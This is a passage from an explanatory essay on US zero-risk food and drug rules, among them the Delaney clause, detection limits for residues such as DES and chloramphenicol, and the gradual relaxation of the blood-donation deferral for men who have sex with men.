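- benomyl, on raisins and tomato products
- mancozeb, on raisins and on the bran and flour of several grains
- phosmet, in cottonseed oil
- trifluralin, in peppermint and spearmint oils

EPA had approved all four before it had evidence that they caused cancer. It now accepted that they did, but called the risk negligible, a term it used for a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million. The National Research Council pointed out that about one American in four gets cancer anyway, so an added risk of one in a million raises that probability from 0.25 to 0.250001.

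Opponents petitioned EPA in 1989 to revoke the approvals, and it refused. In 1992 another appeals court set EPA's decision aside in an opinion by Schroeder. EPA had cited the 1987 study to show that an exception would make the law more sensible, but she held that only Congress could rewrite the law. The Supreme Court let the ruling stand the next year. In the Los Angeles Times article *Zero-Risk Pesticide Policy Is Left Intact by Justices*, an EPA spokesman said the agency would begin revoking the four approvals because it did not "have much option".

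### The bargain of 1996

After these defeats, EPA prepared to cancel the food uses of every pesticide that left residues shown to cause cancer in animals. James Wilson, a risk analyst writing in the magazine Resources in October 1996, thought this would have made strawberries rare and expensive and cut maize and soybean harvests steeply. Before EPA acted, the House passed the Food Quality Protection Act by 417 votes to none, and the Senate approved it unanimously.

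The act left the Delaney clause in place. The Congressional Research Service's *Pesticide Legislation* explains that it redefined "food additive" to exclude pesticide residues, so the clause no longer applied to them. EPA now had to find a "reasonable certainty of no harm" for residues on both raw and processed food. For carcinogens, the House committee expected EPA to interpret this as a lifetime risk of no more than one in a million.

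Farmers and pesticide makers thus escaped the zero-risk rule, but they accepted tighter rules elsewhere. EPA had to add a tenfold safety margin for infants and children unless data showed it was unnecessary. Wilson reports that some members of Congress demanded this margin in return for exempting pesticides from the clause, and he considered the science behind it weak. EPA also had to add up a person's exposure from all sources and review every existing tolerance within ten years. Benefits could still justify a higher residue under an existing tolerance, but only if the risk was at most ten times the safe level in any one year and twice the safe level over a lifetime.

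The clause stayed in force for colours, animal drugs and all other food additives. A separate bill would have replaced it for these substances with a standard of negligible or insignificant risk, but the bill never reached a committee vote. Turner points out that there was less to trade in this case. Environmental groups could accept the end of the ban on pesticides because they gained stricter limits on raw food, where the old law had been loose, but the law on colours had no similar gap.

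### Red No. 3

Red No. 3, also called erythrosine, gives candy, icing and frozen desserts a bright red colour. According to FDA's order in the Federal Register (2025), the government first listed it in 1907. FDA permanently listed it for food and swallowed medicines in 1969. Its listing for cosmetics and external medicines was only provisional, and FDA could extend it while tests continued.

By the mid-1980s, tests had linked the dye to a significant increase in tumours in rats. FDA extended the provisional listing several times to allow more time to find out whether the dye acted indirectly, by disturbing the thyroid gland, which might mean low doses were harmless. Public Citizen challenged these delays in the litigation over the two cosmetic dyes, but Williams would not force a decision while FDA was still evaluating the evidence.

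In February 1990 the FDA let the provisional listing for Red No. 3 lapse because of thyroid tumours in rats. The permanent listing for food remained, so for the next 35 years American manufacturers could use the dye in sweets but not in lipstick.

The Center for Science in the Public Interest, 20 other groups and three individuals petitioned FDA in 2022 to apply the clause to food as well. They cited two studies in which male rats developed cancer after exposure to high levels of the dye. FDA agreed that the dye had caused the cancers, but said it did so through a hormonal mechanism specific to rats that does not occur in humans. In January 2025 it revoked the listing "as a matter of law". The order gave food manufacturers until 15 January 2027 to stop using the dye and makers of swallowed medicines until 18 January 2028. Some other countries still allow certain uses, according to Covington's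 *FDA Announces Revocation of Authorization* (2025), but food imported into the United States has to comply.

The long delay was possible because the clause required a ban once FDA found that an additive caused cancer, but set no deadline for making that finding. It also didn't require FDA to reopen a permanent listing on its own initiative whenever a new study appeared. Officials could not dismiss a risk as trivial, but they could still ask for more research or leave an old approval in place. EPA had done much the same with older pesticides before 1988.

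If FDA is right about the rats, the delay did consumers no harm and probably spared manufacturers a pointless expense. But an agency that openly decides a risk is negligible has to publish reasons that opponents can challenge, and it can avoid this for decades by simply waiting. The delay also made the rule less predictable, because nobody reading the clause in 1995 could have told when the dye would be banned. Kaplow counts predictability among the advantages of rules. Critics disagree that the delay was harmless. Shaheen, in a law review note, considers the evidence linking the dye to cancer well established and the ban long overdue.

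For this dye, the clause now comes close to being a rule that has outlived its evidence. According to FDA, later research removed the reason for treating the rat tumours as a warning about people, but the agency still had to ban the dye. The cost of the ban is harder to establish, because many of the manufacturers that now have to reformulate their products would have had to do so anyway. Haynes Boone's *Citing No Risk to Humans, FDA Revokes Authorization of Color Additive* (2025) notes that California had already banned the dye.

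### The case for a plain ban

Defenders of the clause argue that its critics exaggerated its effect on farming. Turner stresses that it never banned all traces of carcinogenic pesticides from processed food, since the statute allowed residues within the tolerance for the raw crop. Those tolerances were often generous, and a lawyer for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, told him that they were sometimes 100 times higher than the residues found. In 1994 EPA accepted that mancozeb on raisins needed no separate approval after all, because processors now washed the fruit, leaving less residue on it than on the unprocessed grapes.

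The president of the American Farm Bureau Federation, by contrast, predicted a "disaster" in which growers would lose fungicides used on half of Oregon's grape acreage. But the Los Angeles Times (1992) quoted a spokesman for California's farm bureau as saying that growers there did not widely use the four pesticides on processed foods and could probably find substitutes, although they worried about which pesticides might be next. The worry was reasonable, because the National Research Council had identified 778 processed foods that lacked a separate approval and for which EPA had registered pesticides suspected of causing tumours. It expected many of these foods to need one. But much of the clause's reach came from EPA's own policies of counting any increase in concentration and of withdrawing approval for the raw crop too. EPA could have relaxed both policies without asking Congress to change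 the clause.

The other argument for the clause, made by Turner, is that it sensibly left scientists to judge whether a substance causes cancer and elected politicians to judge whether the public should accept the risk. He distrusts FDA's use of discretion. To draw up its first list of additives "generally recognized as safe", which need no approval, FDA consulted 900 scientists. Only 350 replied, and 194 of them endorsed the whole list. FDA dismissed complaints about several substances, including the sweetener cyclamate, and later had to act against those substances. EPA's record also gives Turner's argument some support. The National Research Council found that the agency had allowed pesticides with estimated cancer risks as high as one in 10,000, a hundred times the level it called negligible.

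This resembles Stokey's argument that a simple rule restrains a bad official far more than a good one. Red No. 3 weakens that argument, because an agency that is timid, or captured by the industry it regulates, can protect a product by delaying a decision. The clause did give outsiders a simple case to bring. The groups that petitioned against Red No. 3 had to show only that it caused cancer in rats. They did not have to estimate human exposure or argue about which risks are acceptable. Public Citizen had won on the same ground in 1987, against a dye whose estimated risk was one in 19 billion.

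## Zero-tolerance limits and better detection methods

A zero-tolerance limit forbids any detectable amount of a substance. The 1962 exception to the Delaney clause set such a limit, because it applied only if FDA's approved tests found no residue of a drug in the meat. The law gave no number, so the limit in practice was the smallest amount the tests could reliably find, called the detection limit. As chemists improve their tests, detection limits fall, and a zero-tolerance limit can become a thousand times stricter without any change to the law.

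Hutt (1985) argues in *The Importance of Analytical Chemistry to Food and Drug Regulation* that food law's bans on adulteration have generally changed little since Roman times, while chemists have become far better at detecting it.

### How the limit falls

Instruments give a faint signal even when a sample is clean, so a chemist must decide how far above this background a reading must be to count as a detection. A lower threshold catches more contaminated samples but also fails more clean ones. Currie describes many years of disarray over how to define detection limits, until two international bodies agreed on common definitions in 1995 and 1997. Before that, two laboratories with the same equipment could report different detection limits, and so enforce different limits under the same zero-tolerance rule.

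According to Felsot's *Numbers, Numbers Everywhere* (1998), chemists in the early 1950s could measure pesticides in soil and plants at parts per million, and few laboratories could measure parts per billion, a thousand times lower. Gas chromatography, which vaporises a sample and separates its components, spread through pesticide laboratories in the 1960s. Chemists later coupled it to mass spectrometers, which identify molecules by their mass. By 1985, according to Hutt, some methods worked at parts per quadrillion. That sensitivity still took sophisticated work in 1998, but by then laboratories routinely measured parts per billion and increasingly parts per trillion (one gram in a million tonnes).

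The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose that residues of a pesticide in food are log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, with a median of 0.1 parts per billion and a tenfold spread per standard deviation. About two-thirds of samples then contain between 0.01 and 1 part per billion. If the detection limit is *L* parts per billion, the share of samples that fail is

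1 − Φ(log₁₀ *L* + 1),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The last column of the table gives the share of the total residue that the failing samples contain, assuming all samples are the same size.

| Detection limit | Samples that fail | Share of total residue in failing samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 part per million | 0.003% | 4% |
| 1 part per billion | 16% | 90% |
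| 1 part per trillion | 98% | over 99.9% |

The food is identical in all three rows. Improving the test from parts per million to parts per billion catches most of the residue. Improving it again to parts per trillion catches roughly the last tenth but makes six times as many samples fail. If the risk is proportional to the amount eaten, the first improvement is worth much more than the second.

Something similar happened with atrazine, a weedkiller, in wells in the American Midwest. Laboratories found it in 1 to 2 percent of wells when they reported only concentrations of at least 1 part per billion, and in 46 percent when they lowered the reporting limit to 0.003 parts per billion. Felsot notes that all these concentrations were below the drinking-water standard, and thinks some pesticides had probably been reaching groundwater since soon after farmers first used them. He points out that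 even if regulators cut the limit for DDT in water to one part per quadrillion, a litre could still contain over a billion DDT molecules.

### DES and the meaning of "no residue"

DES, the drug that prompted the exception, is a synthetic oestrogen that makes animals gain weight on less feed. FDA first approved it for poultry in 1947, when scientists already knew it caused cancer in test animals. But they believed no significant residue stayed in the meat, according to the court opinion *Bell v. Goddard*. In 1955 FDA scientists began developing a test to measure the residue.

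During the debate on the 1962 exception, Representative Leonor Sullivan told the House that removing treated chickens from the market had cost $10 million after DES was found in their skin. She warned that better tests would again find residues that older ones had missed. In 1960, industry witnesses had raised the opposite worry, that FDA would keep looking for more sensitive tests and use them to cancel approvals. Flemming, the health secretary, promised that FDA would not change a test until new science clearly showed the need. Congress therefore knew that the limit could change as tests improved, and it let FDA control the limit by choosing the test.

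FDA's approved test for DES, which used the uteruses of mice, found no residue in cattle taken off the drug at least 48 hours before slaughter. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture tried gas chromatography and found small amounts in beef livers. FDA withdrew its approval of DES in feed the next year. In April 1973 it also withdrew approval of DES pellets implanted in the animals' ears, because a study using radioactive DES had found traces 120 days after implantation. The D.C. Circuit's *Hess & Clark, Division of Rhodia, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (1974) records that FDA saw no evidence of a public health hazard in either case and let farmers sell animals they had already treated.

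The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set aside the order on pellets because FDA had not given the manufacturers a hearing. Environmental Law Reporter (1974) explains that the court also emphasised that FDA could not invoke the Delaney clause based on a test it had not approved. The manufacturers argued that the radioactive traces came from an impurity, not from DES itself.

Meanwhile, the evidence against DES had become much stronger. In 1971 doctors in Boston linked a rare vaginal cancer in young women to DES that their mothers had taken during pregnancy. In 1979, after the hearing, FDA concluded that nobody had shown any level of DES residue to be safe and that the residues were significant for public health. It withdrew the remaining approvals and revoked the mouse test. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Rhone-Poulenc, Inc., Hess & Clark Division v. Food and Drug Administration*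 (1981) reports that the appeals court upheld the ban. A critic of the beef industry complained in *The chemical jungle* (1990) that the ban came some 40 years after the first evidence of cancer. DES is thus a poor example of a rule that outlived its evidence, because better tests exposed an approval that had depended on a weak test.

FDA still had to decide how sensitive a test should be for other drugs. "How hard do you have to look?" asked the Cato Institute's *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, which pointed out that no test can look hard enough to prove that nothing is there. In 1973 FDA proposed to require tests sensitive enough to detect a residue that posed a lifetime cancer risk of one in 100 million. It relaxed this to one in a million in 1977. In 1987 it went further and defined "no residue" itself by that risk, in three steps:

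1. From animal experiments, estimate the concentration in the whole diet that gives the animals a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million.
2. Convert it into a concentration for each kind of meat, milk or eggs, allowing for how much of each people eat.
3. Treat any smaller concentration as "no residue", even if the approved test detects it.

The Justice Department rejected the third step. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) that a residue an approved test detects cannot be "no residue" in the ordinary meaning of the words. But it also concluded that FDA could consider risk when choosing a test and did not have to adopt the most sensitive one available.

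This let FDA keep the one-in-a-million figure. FDA's *Revision of the Definition of the Term "No Residue"* (2002) deleted the definition and used the figure to set the minimum sensitivity of the test. A drug's maker must now supply a test that can detect the residue at the concentration corresponding to that risk, and FDA can approve the drug only if the test finds nothing. The actual limit will usually be somewhat stricter than one in a million, because the test will probably detect smaller amounts than it has to. FDA expected the change to cost manufacturers very little, and nobody commented on the proposal.

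Under this arrangement, the limit stays the same until FDA approves a different test. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), for example, forbids residues of the solvent n-methyl-2-pyrrolidone in cattle "as determined by" a method dated 26 September 2011.

Keeping the test fixed creates a different problem, because the test can become outdated. FDA (2020) proposed to revoke the approved test for carbadox, a carcinogenic drug given to pigs. The test measures one chemical as a marker for all the residues that might cause cancer, and FDA doubted that the marker was a reliable guide to the others. It revoked the test in 2023. In that case, keeping the test risked making the rule too lenient.

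### Acrylonitrile bottles

In the 1970s Monsanto developed an unbreakable plastic drinks bottle made from acrylonitrile. A little acrylonitrile always remained loose in the plastic, and some of it could pass into the drink. In 1975 the FDA allowed up to 80 parts per million in the bottle wall and 300 parts per billion in the drink. Two years later, after animal tests showed harmful effects, it moved to ban the bottles.

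Monsanto then offered a new bottle with only about 3.3 parts per million of acrylonitrile in its wall. A test that could detect 10 parts per billion found none in the liquid. FDA banned the bottle anyway. It inferred, partly from measurements on older bottles, that some acrylonitrile must still escape. It also suggested that any escape, however small, made acrylonitrile a food additive, which the maker then had to prove safe.

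By the time the appeals court decided the case, chemists could detect acrylonitrile at 0.1 parts per billion, a hundredth of the previous detection limit. The new measurements showed that the bottle did leak the chemical, and Monsanto stopped disputing it. But its expert now claimed, citing similar data, that a different bottle, with less than 0.1 parts per million of acrylonitrile in its wall, would not leak any in normal use.

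In the D.C. Circuit's *Monsanto Co. v. Kennedy* (1979), Judge Leventhal noted that any two substances in contact will, in principle, exchange some molecules. If that were enough to make a substance a food additive, everything that touched food would be one. He held that FDA must find, with fair confidence, that more than an insignificant amount gets into the food. FDA could rely on an amount too small to detect if it could predict that amount from good data, and it could ignore an amount too small to raise a safety concern. The court sent the case back to FDA, which in 1984 approved acrylonitrile bottles with no more than 0.1 parts per million in the wall.

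Leventhal's approach made the detection limit much less important, because officials had to judge whether an amount mattered even if a test could not detect it, and also when it could. Eight years later, the same court refused to let FDA make an exception for cosmetic dyes that posed trivial risks. The two rulings are compatible because Leventhal was interpreting the definition of a food additive, and the Delaney clause applies to a substance in food packaging only if it meets that definition.

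### Antibiotics in imported shrimp

Chloramphenicol is an antibiotic that can, in rare cases, cause fatal bone marrow failure. The European Union (EU) banned its use in food animals in 1994 because its scientists could not identify a safe residue level. In 2001 inspectors found it in imported shrimp. *Screening and confirmation of chloramphenicol in shrimp tissue using ELISA* (Impens, Reybroeck and colleagues, 2003) cites two 2001 decisions that required certain fishery products from China, Vietnam and Indonesia to pass a test for chloramphenicol. In January 2002 the EU suspended imports of most Chinese animal products.

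Inspectors in Europe could not watch a shrimp pond in Vietnam, so they tested the shrimp for chloramphenicol residue as a sign that the farmer had used the drug. A more sensitive test can catch a farmer who stopped using it some weeks before harvest. At very low concentrations, though, the residue may not come from the farmer's use of the drug. A soil bacterium makes chloramphenicol naturally, and the Global Seafood Alliance's *Zero tolerance both problematic, 'ever-moving'* suggests that some positive results may reflect a natural background level. The alliance is an industry body with an interest in looser limits, but its objection is reasonable, because a trace with several possible sources is weak evidence of illegal use.

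The same article reports that one type of mass spectrometer had become ten times more sensitive in six years. FDA's *Laboratory Information Bulletin LIB 4290* describes a method for shrimp with an estimated detection limit of 0.08 parts per billion, but the method could reliably measure only amounts of 0.3 parts per billion or more. Under a pure zero-tolerance rule, whether a shipment was accepted could depend on which port it entered and how new the laboratory's equipment was.

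In 2003 the EU required its official laboratories to be able to detect the banned antibiotic chloramphenicol at 0.3 parts per billion and the breakdown products of nitrofurans, another banned group of antibiotics, at 1 part per billion. In 2005 it required officials to reject imports that reached these levels. The Global Seafood Alliance's *Precaution is no substitute for knowledge* objects that these limits still reflected what laboratories could detect and not what would harm anyone.

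The EU now calls such figures reference points for action. In 2019 it lowered them to 0.15 parts per billion for chloramphenicol and 0.5 for the nitrofuran products, starting in November 2022. Officials must keep food at or above the reference point off the market. Food below it may be sold, but officials must investigate if low-level findings recur. The alliance's objection still partly applies, because better instruments made the lower figures possible. But the EU now has to publish any new figure, and exporters had three years' notice of these.

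### The animal test for cancer

Better chemistry finds more residues, while more animal testing finds more carcinogens, and both extend the reach of a rule like the Delaney clause.

In a standard cancer test, scientists give groups of about 50 rats or mice a chemical for up to two years. One group receives roughly the highest dose the animals can tolerate without dying early from effects other than cancer. The dose has to be high because the groups are small. If a chemical gave one animal in a hundred a tumour that never otherwise occurs, a group of 50 would show no such tumour about 60 percent of the time, and a risk of one in a million would almost certainly go undetected.

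Bruce Ames and Lois Gold, of the University of California at Berkeley, compiled the results of these tests and reported in 1990 that about half of the chemicals tested in both rats and mice had caused cancer. Natural chemicals did so about as often as synthetic ones. Of 52 pesticides that plants make to defend themselves, 27 had tested positive, and many of these occur in ordinary fruit and vegetables. Their explanation was that very high doses kill cells, the surviving cells divide to replace them, and frequent division makes mutations more likely. A chemical that causes tumours this way at a high dose might cause few or none at the doses people eat.

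Scientists at the US government's environmental health institute raised two objections. First, they argued that researchers tend to test chemicals they already suspect. Fung, Barrett and Huff (1995) examined 400 chemicals from the government's testing programme. About two-thirds of those chosen as suspects caused cancer, compared with about a fifth of those chosen because many people were exposed to them. Second, Hoel and colleagues (1988) found that in most positive tests, the proposed explanation, damage to the affected organs, could not account for all the tumours.

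The first objection greatly weakens any claim that half of all chemicals are carcinogens. It does less to defend a rule that treats all positive results alike, since even a fifth of widely used chemicals would be a very large number. The second objection means that a high-dose tumour cannot be assumed to be a product of the dose. Regulators need to know how each chemical causes cancer. FDA had that information for Red No. 3 but could not act on it.

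### A goal of zero and a limit above it

American drinking-water law separates health goals from enforceable limits. For each contaminant, EPA sets a goal at a level where it expects no harm to health, with a margin of safety. For carcinogens, the goal is normally zero. EPA then sets the legal limit as close to the goal as is feasible, given treatment technology, cost and what laboratories can measure.

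In April 2024 EPA used this approach for PFAS, a family of very persistent industrial chemicals. It set a goal of zero for two of them, PFOA and PFOS, and a limit of 4 parts per trillion for each, about the lowest concentration that laboratories across the country could measure reliably. The limit therefore reflects the instruments available when it was set, but it does not change automatically when instruments improve. EPA must review its limits at least every six years, and the law requires any revision to protect health at least as well as before, so a limit is much easier to tighten than to loosen.

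The rule faced opposition over its cost, which EPA had estimated at about $1.5 billion a year. In May 2025 the agency announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give water suppliers until 2031, instead of 2029, to meet them. It also planned to withdraw the limits on four other PFAS, and in September it asked the D.C. Circuit to strike those down. The court had not ruled by the start of 2026, so all the limits were still law. A supplier whose water contains 1 part per trillion of PFOA misses EPA's goal but complies with the limit, even if its laboratory can detect the chemical.

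## The ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men

Better tests made zero-tolerance food limits stricter, but in blood donation they slowly removed the reason for a strict rule. In September 1985 FDA recommended that blood centres turn away any man who had had sex with another man, even once, since 1977. Blood services call such a rule a deferral, and this one had no end date. It lasted 30 years, although FDA had issued it as guidance, which blood centres were not legally required to follow.

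### Choosing donors without a test

In 1982 and 1983 doctors realised that AIDS, first identified in gay men, could also spread through transfusions and clotting factor, the blood product that people with haemophilia need. Nobody knew the cause, so there was no test, and blood centres could only question donors. From March 1983 the FDA recommended that blood centres tell donors about the known risk factors, and centres began turning away people at higher risk. According to the FDA's *Recommendations for Evaluating Donor Eligibility Using Individual Risk-Based Questions* (2023), these measures reduced the risk significantly, but thousands of people still caught HIV from blood and clotting factor before testing became possible.

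Scientists linked HIV to AIDS in 1984, and FDA approved the first screening tests in 1985. It introduced the lifetime deferral a few months later, when tests were already available. FDA based the deferral on the strong clustering of AIDS among men who have sex with men and on the high rates of HIV infection that researchers had since found among them. The tests looked for antibodies, which the body takes weeks to produce, so a recently infected donor could test negative. A lifetime was far longer than this delay required, but excluding the whole group was reasonable given what was known at the time. Doctors had known about the virus for barely a year and could hardly be sure that every infected person would eventually test positive.

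### How the window closed

The window period is the time between catching HIV and the point at which a test can reliably detect it. American blood centres shortened it by adopting better tests. Antibody tests, used from 1985, left a window of several weeks. In the mid-1990s, centres added a test for p24, a viral protein that appears in the blood before antibodies do. From 1999 they used nucleic acid tests, which detect the virus's genetic material and find an infection even earlier. America's Blood Centers (2023), an association of blood banks, puts the window at 10 days or less and calls even a three-month deferral "highly conservative".

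Epidemiologists estimate the remaining risk by multiplying the rate of new infections among donors by the length of the window. If *I* is the number of new infections per person per year and *W* is the window in days, the chance that a donation comes from someone in the window is roughly

I × W / 365.

Suppose 2.22 in every 100,000 donors catch HIV each year, a rate American researchers recently measured. If the test can't detect HIV for the first six weeks after infection, it would miss about 2.6 infected donations in every million, compared with about 0.6 if that window is 10 days.

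FDA estimates that the risk of HIV infection was about 1 in 2,500 per unit of blood before testing and about 1 in 1.47 million per transfusion in 2022, nearly 600 times lower. Testing and donor selection both contributed to the drop, and the figures don't separate their effects. FDA cites a 2012 review for the 2022 figure, and newer estimates put the risk even lower.

A deferral protects against the window period only if it is longer than the window. Once it is, a test will detect any infection from before the deferral began, so a longer deferral gives no further protection against the window period. A man whose only sexual contact with another man was in 1978 was still ineligible in 2014, although tests could by then detect an infection within days of its start. Someone who had come into contact with another person's blood had to wait only 12 months.

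The lifetime ban still offered some protection against mistakes. If more infected people give blood, the laboratory handles more infected units, and staff may release one by accident or a test may fail. Most of the later debate about safety was about how often this happens.

### Three changes in eight years

US health officials discussed the ban at public meetings in 1997, 1998, 2000, 2006 and 2010 without changing it. Meanwhile, Australia became the first country to adopt a national 12-month deferral in 2000, according to *Perceived risk of HIV transmission by blood transfusion*, and an assessment published in 2010 found no evidence of increased risk. England replaced its permanent ban with a 12-month deferral in 2011.

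In 2010 the US government set up a working group of six health agencies and offices, which commissioned four kinds of research. One study looked at how often blood centres mistakenly release blood that should stay in quarantine. The others examined whether donors understood the screening questions, which behaviours put donors at risk of HIV, and what men who have sex with men thought of the policy. The results arrived in 2014. Two advisory committees agreed that the evidence supported a 12-month deferral, and the FDA recommended one in December 2015.

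FDA had also launched the Transfusion-Transmissible Infections Monitoring System (TTIMS) to find out what such a change would do. TTIMS combines data from four large blood collectors. Together they handle more than 60 percent of the roughly 11 million donations Americans make each year, according to ASCLS (2026), a society of laboratory professionals. TTIMS can estimate how many first-time donors caught HIV recently, even with only one sample from each. If a sample contains the virus but no antibodies, the infection is very new. If it contains antibodies, a further test measures the strength of their response, which grows with time.

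In its first two years under the 12-month deferral, TTIMS found no increase in risk. By then, Britain and Canada had moved to three months without reporting any problems. On this evidence, FDA cut the American deferral to three months in April 2020. The change took effect immediately because the Covid-19 pandemic had caused a shortage of blood. FDA also replaced the indefinite deferrals for sex workers and people who inject drugs with three-month ones.

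The third change, in May 2023, replaced the proxy, a time limit for the whole group, with questions about individual risk. FDA had funded a pilot study, ADVANCE (Assessing Donor Variability and New Concepts in Eligibility), of men who have sex with men and were interested in giving blood. It examined whether questions about particular risks, such as anal sex, could replace the time limit, and how many of the men took drugs to prevent HIV. FDA also relied heavily on evidence from Britain and Canada, which had introduced individual questions in 2021 and 2022. Studies there had identified new or multiple partners, combined with anal sex, as the most significant risk.

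American blood centres now ask every donor about new and multiple partners in the past three months. Anyone who reports either is also asked about anal sex in that period, and must wait three months if they have had it. A man in a long relationship with one other man can therefore donate, while a woman who has had anal sex with a new boyfriend cannot, although the old rule would usually have accepted her. England adopted a 12-month deferral four years before the United States, and individual questions two years before. New Zealand introduced individual questions in May 2026. China still has a lifetime ban, according to *Time-limited deferral scenarios and blood donation intentions*.

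### Infections after each change

The following table gives new HIV infections per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one donor followed for one year.

| Change in deferral | Donors | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime to 12 months | First-time | 2.62 | 2.85 |
| 12 months to 3 months | First-time | 2.82 | 1.88 |
| 12 months to 3 months | All | 2.22 | 1.03 |

The first row comes from ContagionLive's *Has the Incidence of HIV Changed With New FDA Rules*, which reports on a TTIMS study of 4.8 million donations. The small rise was not statistically significant. The second row comes from *HIV incidence in US first-time blood donors* (Belov, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025), and the third from a larger analysis of all donors. *Current advances in 2025* (Saifee, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) summarises both and reports that the declines were statistically significant. The estimated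 risk from donations in the window period also fell, from 0.45 to 0.23 per million (about 1 in 4.3 million).

These figures don't show that a shorter deferral made blood safer, because HIV infections may have fallen among donors for other reasons. AJMC's *Overall Incidence of HIV in Donated Blood Declined* (2025) notes that the researchers could not adjust for outside factors. But the larger analysis covered 43.2 million donations, so a large increase in risk would have been hard to miss.

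There is less data on the 2023 change, but it supports the same conclusion. A comparison of more than 18 million donations from the 15 months before and after four large collectors adopted individual questions found no increase in HIV or hepatitis B, according to *No Change in HIV Prevalence in Blood Collections Following Implementation of IDA* (2025), a report from AABB, the main American association for transfusion medicine.

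Another worry was that looser rules would attract people who had recently taken a risk and wanted a free HIV test. Such donors would be unusually likely to be in the window period. If many had come, the average infected donor would have caught HIV more recently than before. But AABB's *TTIMS Data Confirm No Increased Risk of Transfusion-Transmission of HIV* (2025) reports that first-time donors with HIV had on average been infected for longer than in earlier years.

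### Why the lifetime ban lasted

By 1999 the window period no longer came close to justifying a lifetime ban, and by 2010 Australia had ten years' experience of a shorter deferral. FDA kept the ban until the end of 2015, partly because of what had happened to people with haemophilia. Manufacturers made clotting factor from the pooled plasma of many donors, so one infected donor could contaminate a whole batch. Later inquiries in France, Japan and Britain blamed officials and blood services for acting too slowly, and officials concluded that they should err on the side of excluding donors. But the danger to people with haemophilia had largely gone by then, because manufacturers had learned to remove or inactivate viruses in plasma products. FDA knows of no HIV transmission through a US-licensed plasma product in the past three decades.

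An official who relaxed the rule could also be blamed for any infection that followed, whereas nobody could identify a patient harmed because a particular man had not given blood. *Effect of donor exclusion criteria on blood safety and volume of donations* (Mosselmans, Janssen and colleagues, 2026) describes how people can judge the same estimate differently. A blood bank may find a 300 percent increase in HIV risk intolerable, while the public may reasonably accept it if it amounts to 0.04 more infected units per million donations.

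The ban also made it hard to collect evidence against it. To learn whether blood from men who have sex with men was riskier after screening, researchers needed donors from that group, and the rule excluded all of them. Men who donated against the rule may not have been typical. A 2015 review, *Is Having Sex with Other Men a Risk Factor for Transfusion-Transmissible Infections*, found only two studies that directly compared male donors who had sex with men with other donors, and one included just 52 such men. American officials therefore had to wait for data from countries that had changed their rules first, or build models.

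### What the models predict

Mosselmans and colleagues reviewed 14 modelling studies of looser rules, all from high-income countries. A typical model starts with the number of men who would become eligible and the share of them with undiagnosed HIV. It then estimates how many infected donations would get through because of the window period, a failed test or a laboratory error.

Risk increased in every plausible scenario, by 0.004 percent to 300 percent. The absolute increases ranged from 0.001 to 0.12 infected units per million donations. That would mean at most two more infected units a year among the 17 million donations made in the World Health Organization's European region, which extends well beyond the EU. The 300 percent figure comes from a Canadian model of replacing a three-month deferral with individual questions. It looks large because the risk started very low, rising from about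 0.01 to about 0.05 per million.

Only two of the 14 studies validated their models, and the results depend on how many donors conceal their behaviour, which nobody knows precisely. Researchers could check the predictions of six studies published between 2003 and 2013, and all six predicted more HIV-positive male donors than blood services in Australia, Britain and Canada later found. Later models may also overstate the risk because they leave out the effect of preventive drugs on the spread of HIV.

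### The case for caution

Men who have sex with men are still much more likely than other people to have HIV. In New Zealand they have been about 350 times more likely than heterosexuals to be diagnosed with it, according to Saxton, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Eligibility to donate blood under an individual donor assessment policy*. An Israeli study, *Should Men who have sex with Men be allowed to donate blood*, put the prevalence of HIV among them at 115 times that of people with no known risk factor. Testing has made this difference much less important for blood safety, but asking donors about risk still does some good. One American model predicted 49 more HIV-positive units a year if blood centres stopped asking about risk altogether, including about injecting drugs and sex work, although Mosselmans and colleagues have very little confidence in that estimate.

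Drugs for preventing and treating HIV create a newer problem for blood donation. Many men at high risk now take pre-exposure prophylaxis (PrEP), which is very effective but can delay a positive test in the rare cases where a user is infected. HIV treatment can reduce the virus to undetectable levels, at which people do not pass it on through sex, but a transfusion can still transmit it because it puts a large volume of blood straight into a vein. FDA therefore recommends permanently deferring anyone who has ever taken HIV treatment. People on PrEP must wait three months after their last pill or two years after their last injection. The two-year wait now also covers lenacapavir, an injection approved for PrEP in 2025 that protects for up to six months.

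These rules depend on donors telling the truth, and some do not. AABB's *What the Latest TTIMS Data Says About Blood Safety* (2023) reports that 19.7 percent of 869 tested samples from HIV-positive donors contained antiretroviral drugs of the type used for both treatment and PrEP. For *Pre‐exposure prophylaxis use in blood donors in England* (2026), Debrah, Reynolds and colleagues tested blood from 84 male donors who had tested positive for syphilis in 2023. They found PrEP drugs in six samples, and in none of 150 samples from other new donors. Syphilis cases among English donors rose from 4.09 to 10.32 per 100,000 donations between 2018 and 2024.

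The English results support better questions and closer monitoring, but they are weak evidence against the 2021 change. Undeclared PrEP use was about as common among men with syphilis before the change (5.9 percent) as after it (7.1 percent), and syphilis was spreading nationwide. The number of HIV-positive donors who had sex with men rose from five in the three and a half years before the change to ten in the same period after it, but these numbers are too small for the increase to be statistically significant.

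The best argument for keeping some form of donor selection concerns diseases for which no test exists. Mosselmans and colleagues point to the 2022 outbreak of mpox, which spread mainly through sex between men. If another such disease turned out to spread through blood, blood services would have only screening questions to rely on, as they did in 1983. This supports keeping the power to impose a broad deferral quickly, but not leaving one in place for decades after good tests arrive.

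### Lost donors and stigma

The ban reduced the blood supply fairly little. In the modelling studies, replacing a permanent ban with a one-year deferral increased the number of new donors each year by 0.88 to 1.3 percent. Across all the changes modelled, the gain ranged from 0.04 to 2.1 percent. A 1 percent gain would still be useful during a shortage, and in the United States it would mean about 110,000 more donations a year if donations rose in proportion to the number of donors.

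The shorter deferrals let fewer men who have sex with men donate than might be expected. Saxton and colleagues used a 2022 survey of these men in New Zealand, which then had a three-month deferral. Of the 2,877 men whose eligibility they could assess, the rule excluded 84 percent because they had had sex with a man in the previous three months. Only 13 percent could donate under that rule, compared with an estimated 41 percent under the individual questions that New Zealand has since adopted. The survey recruited men partly through dating apps and gay venues, so it probably overstates how sexually active the whole group is.

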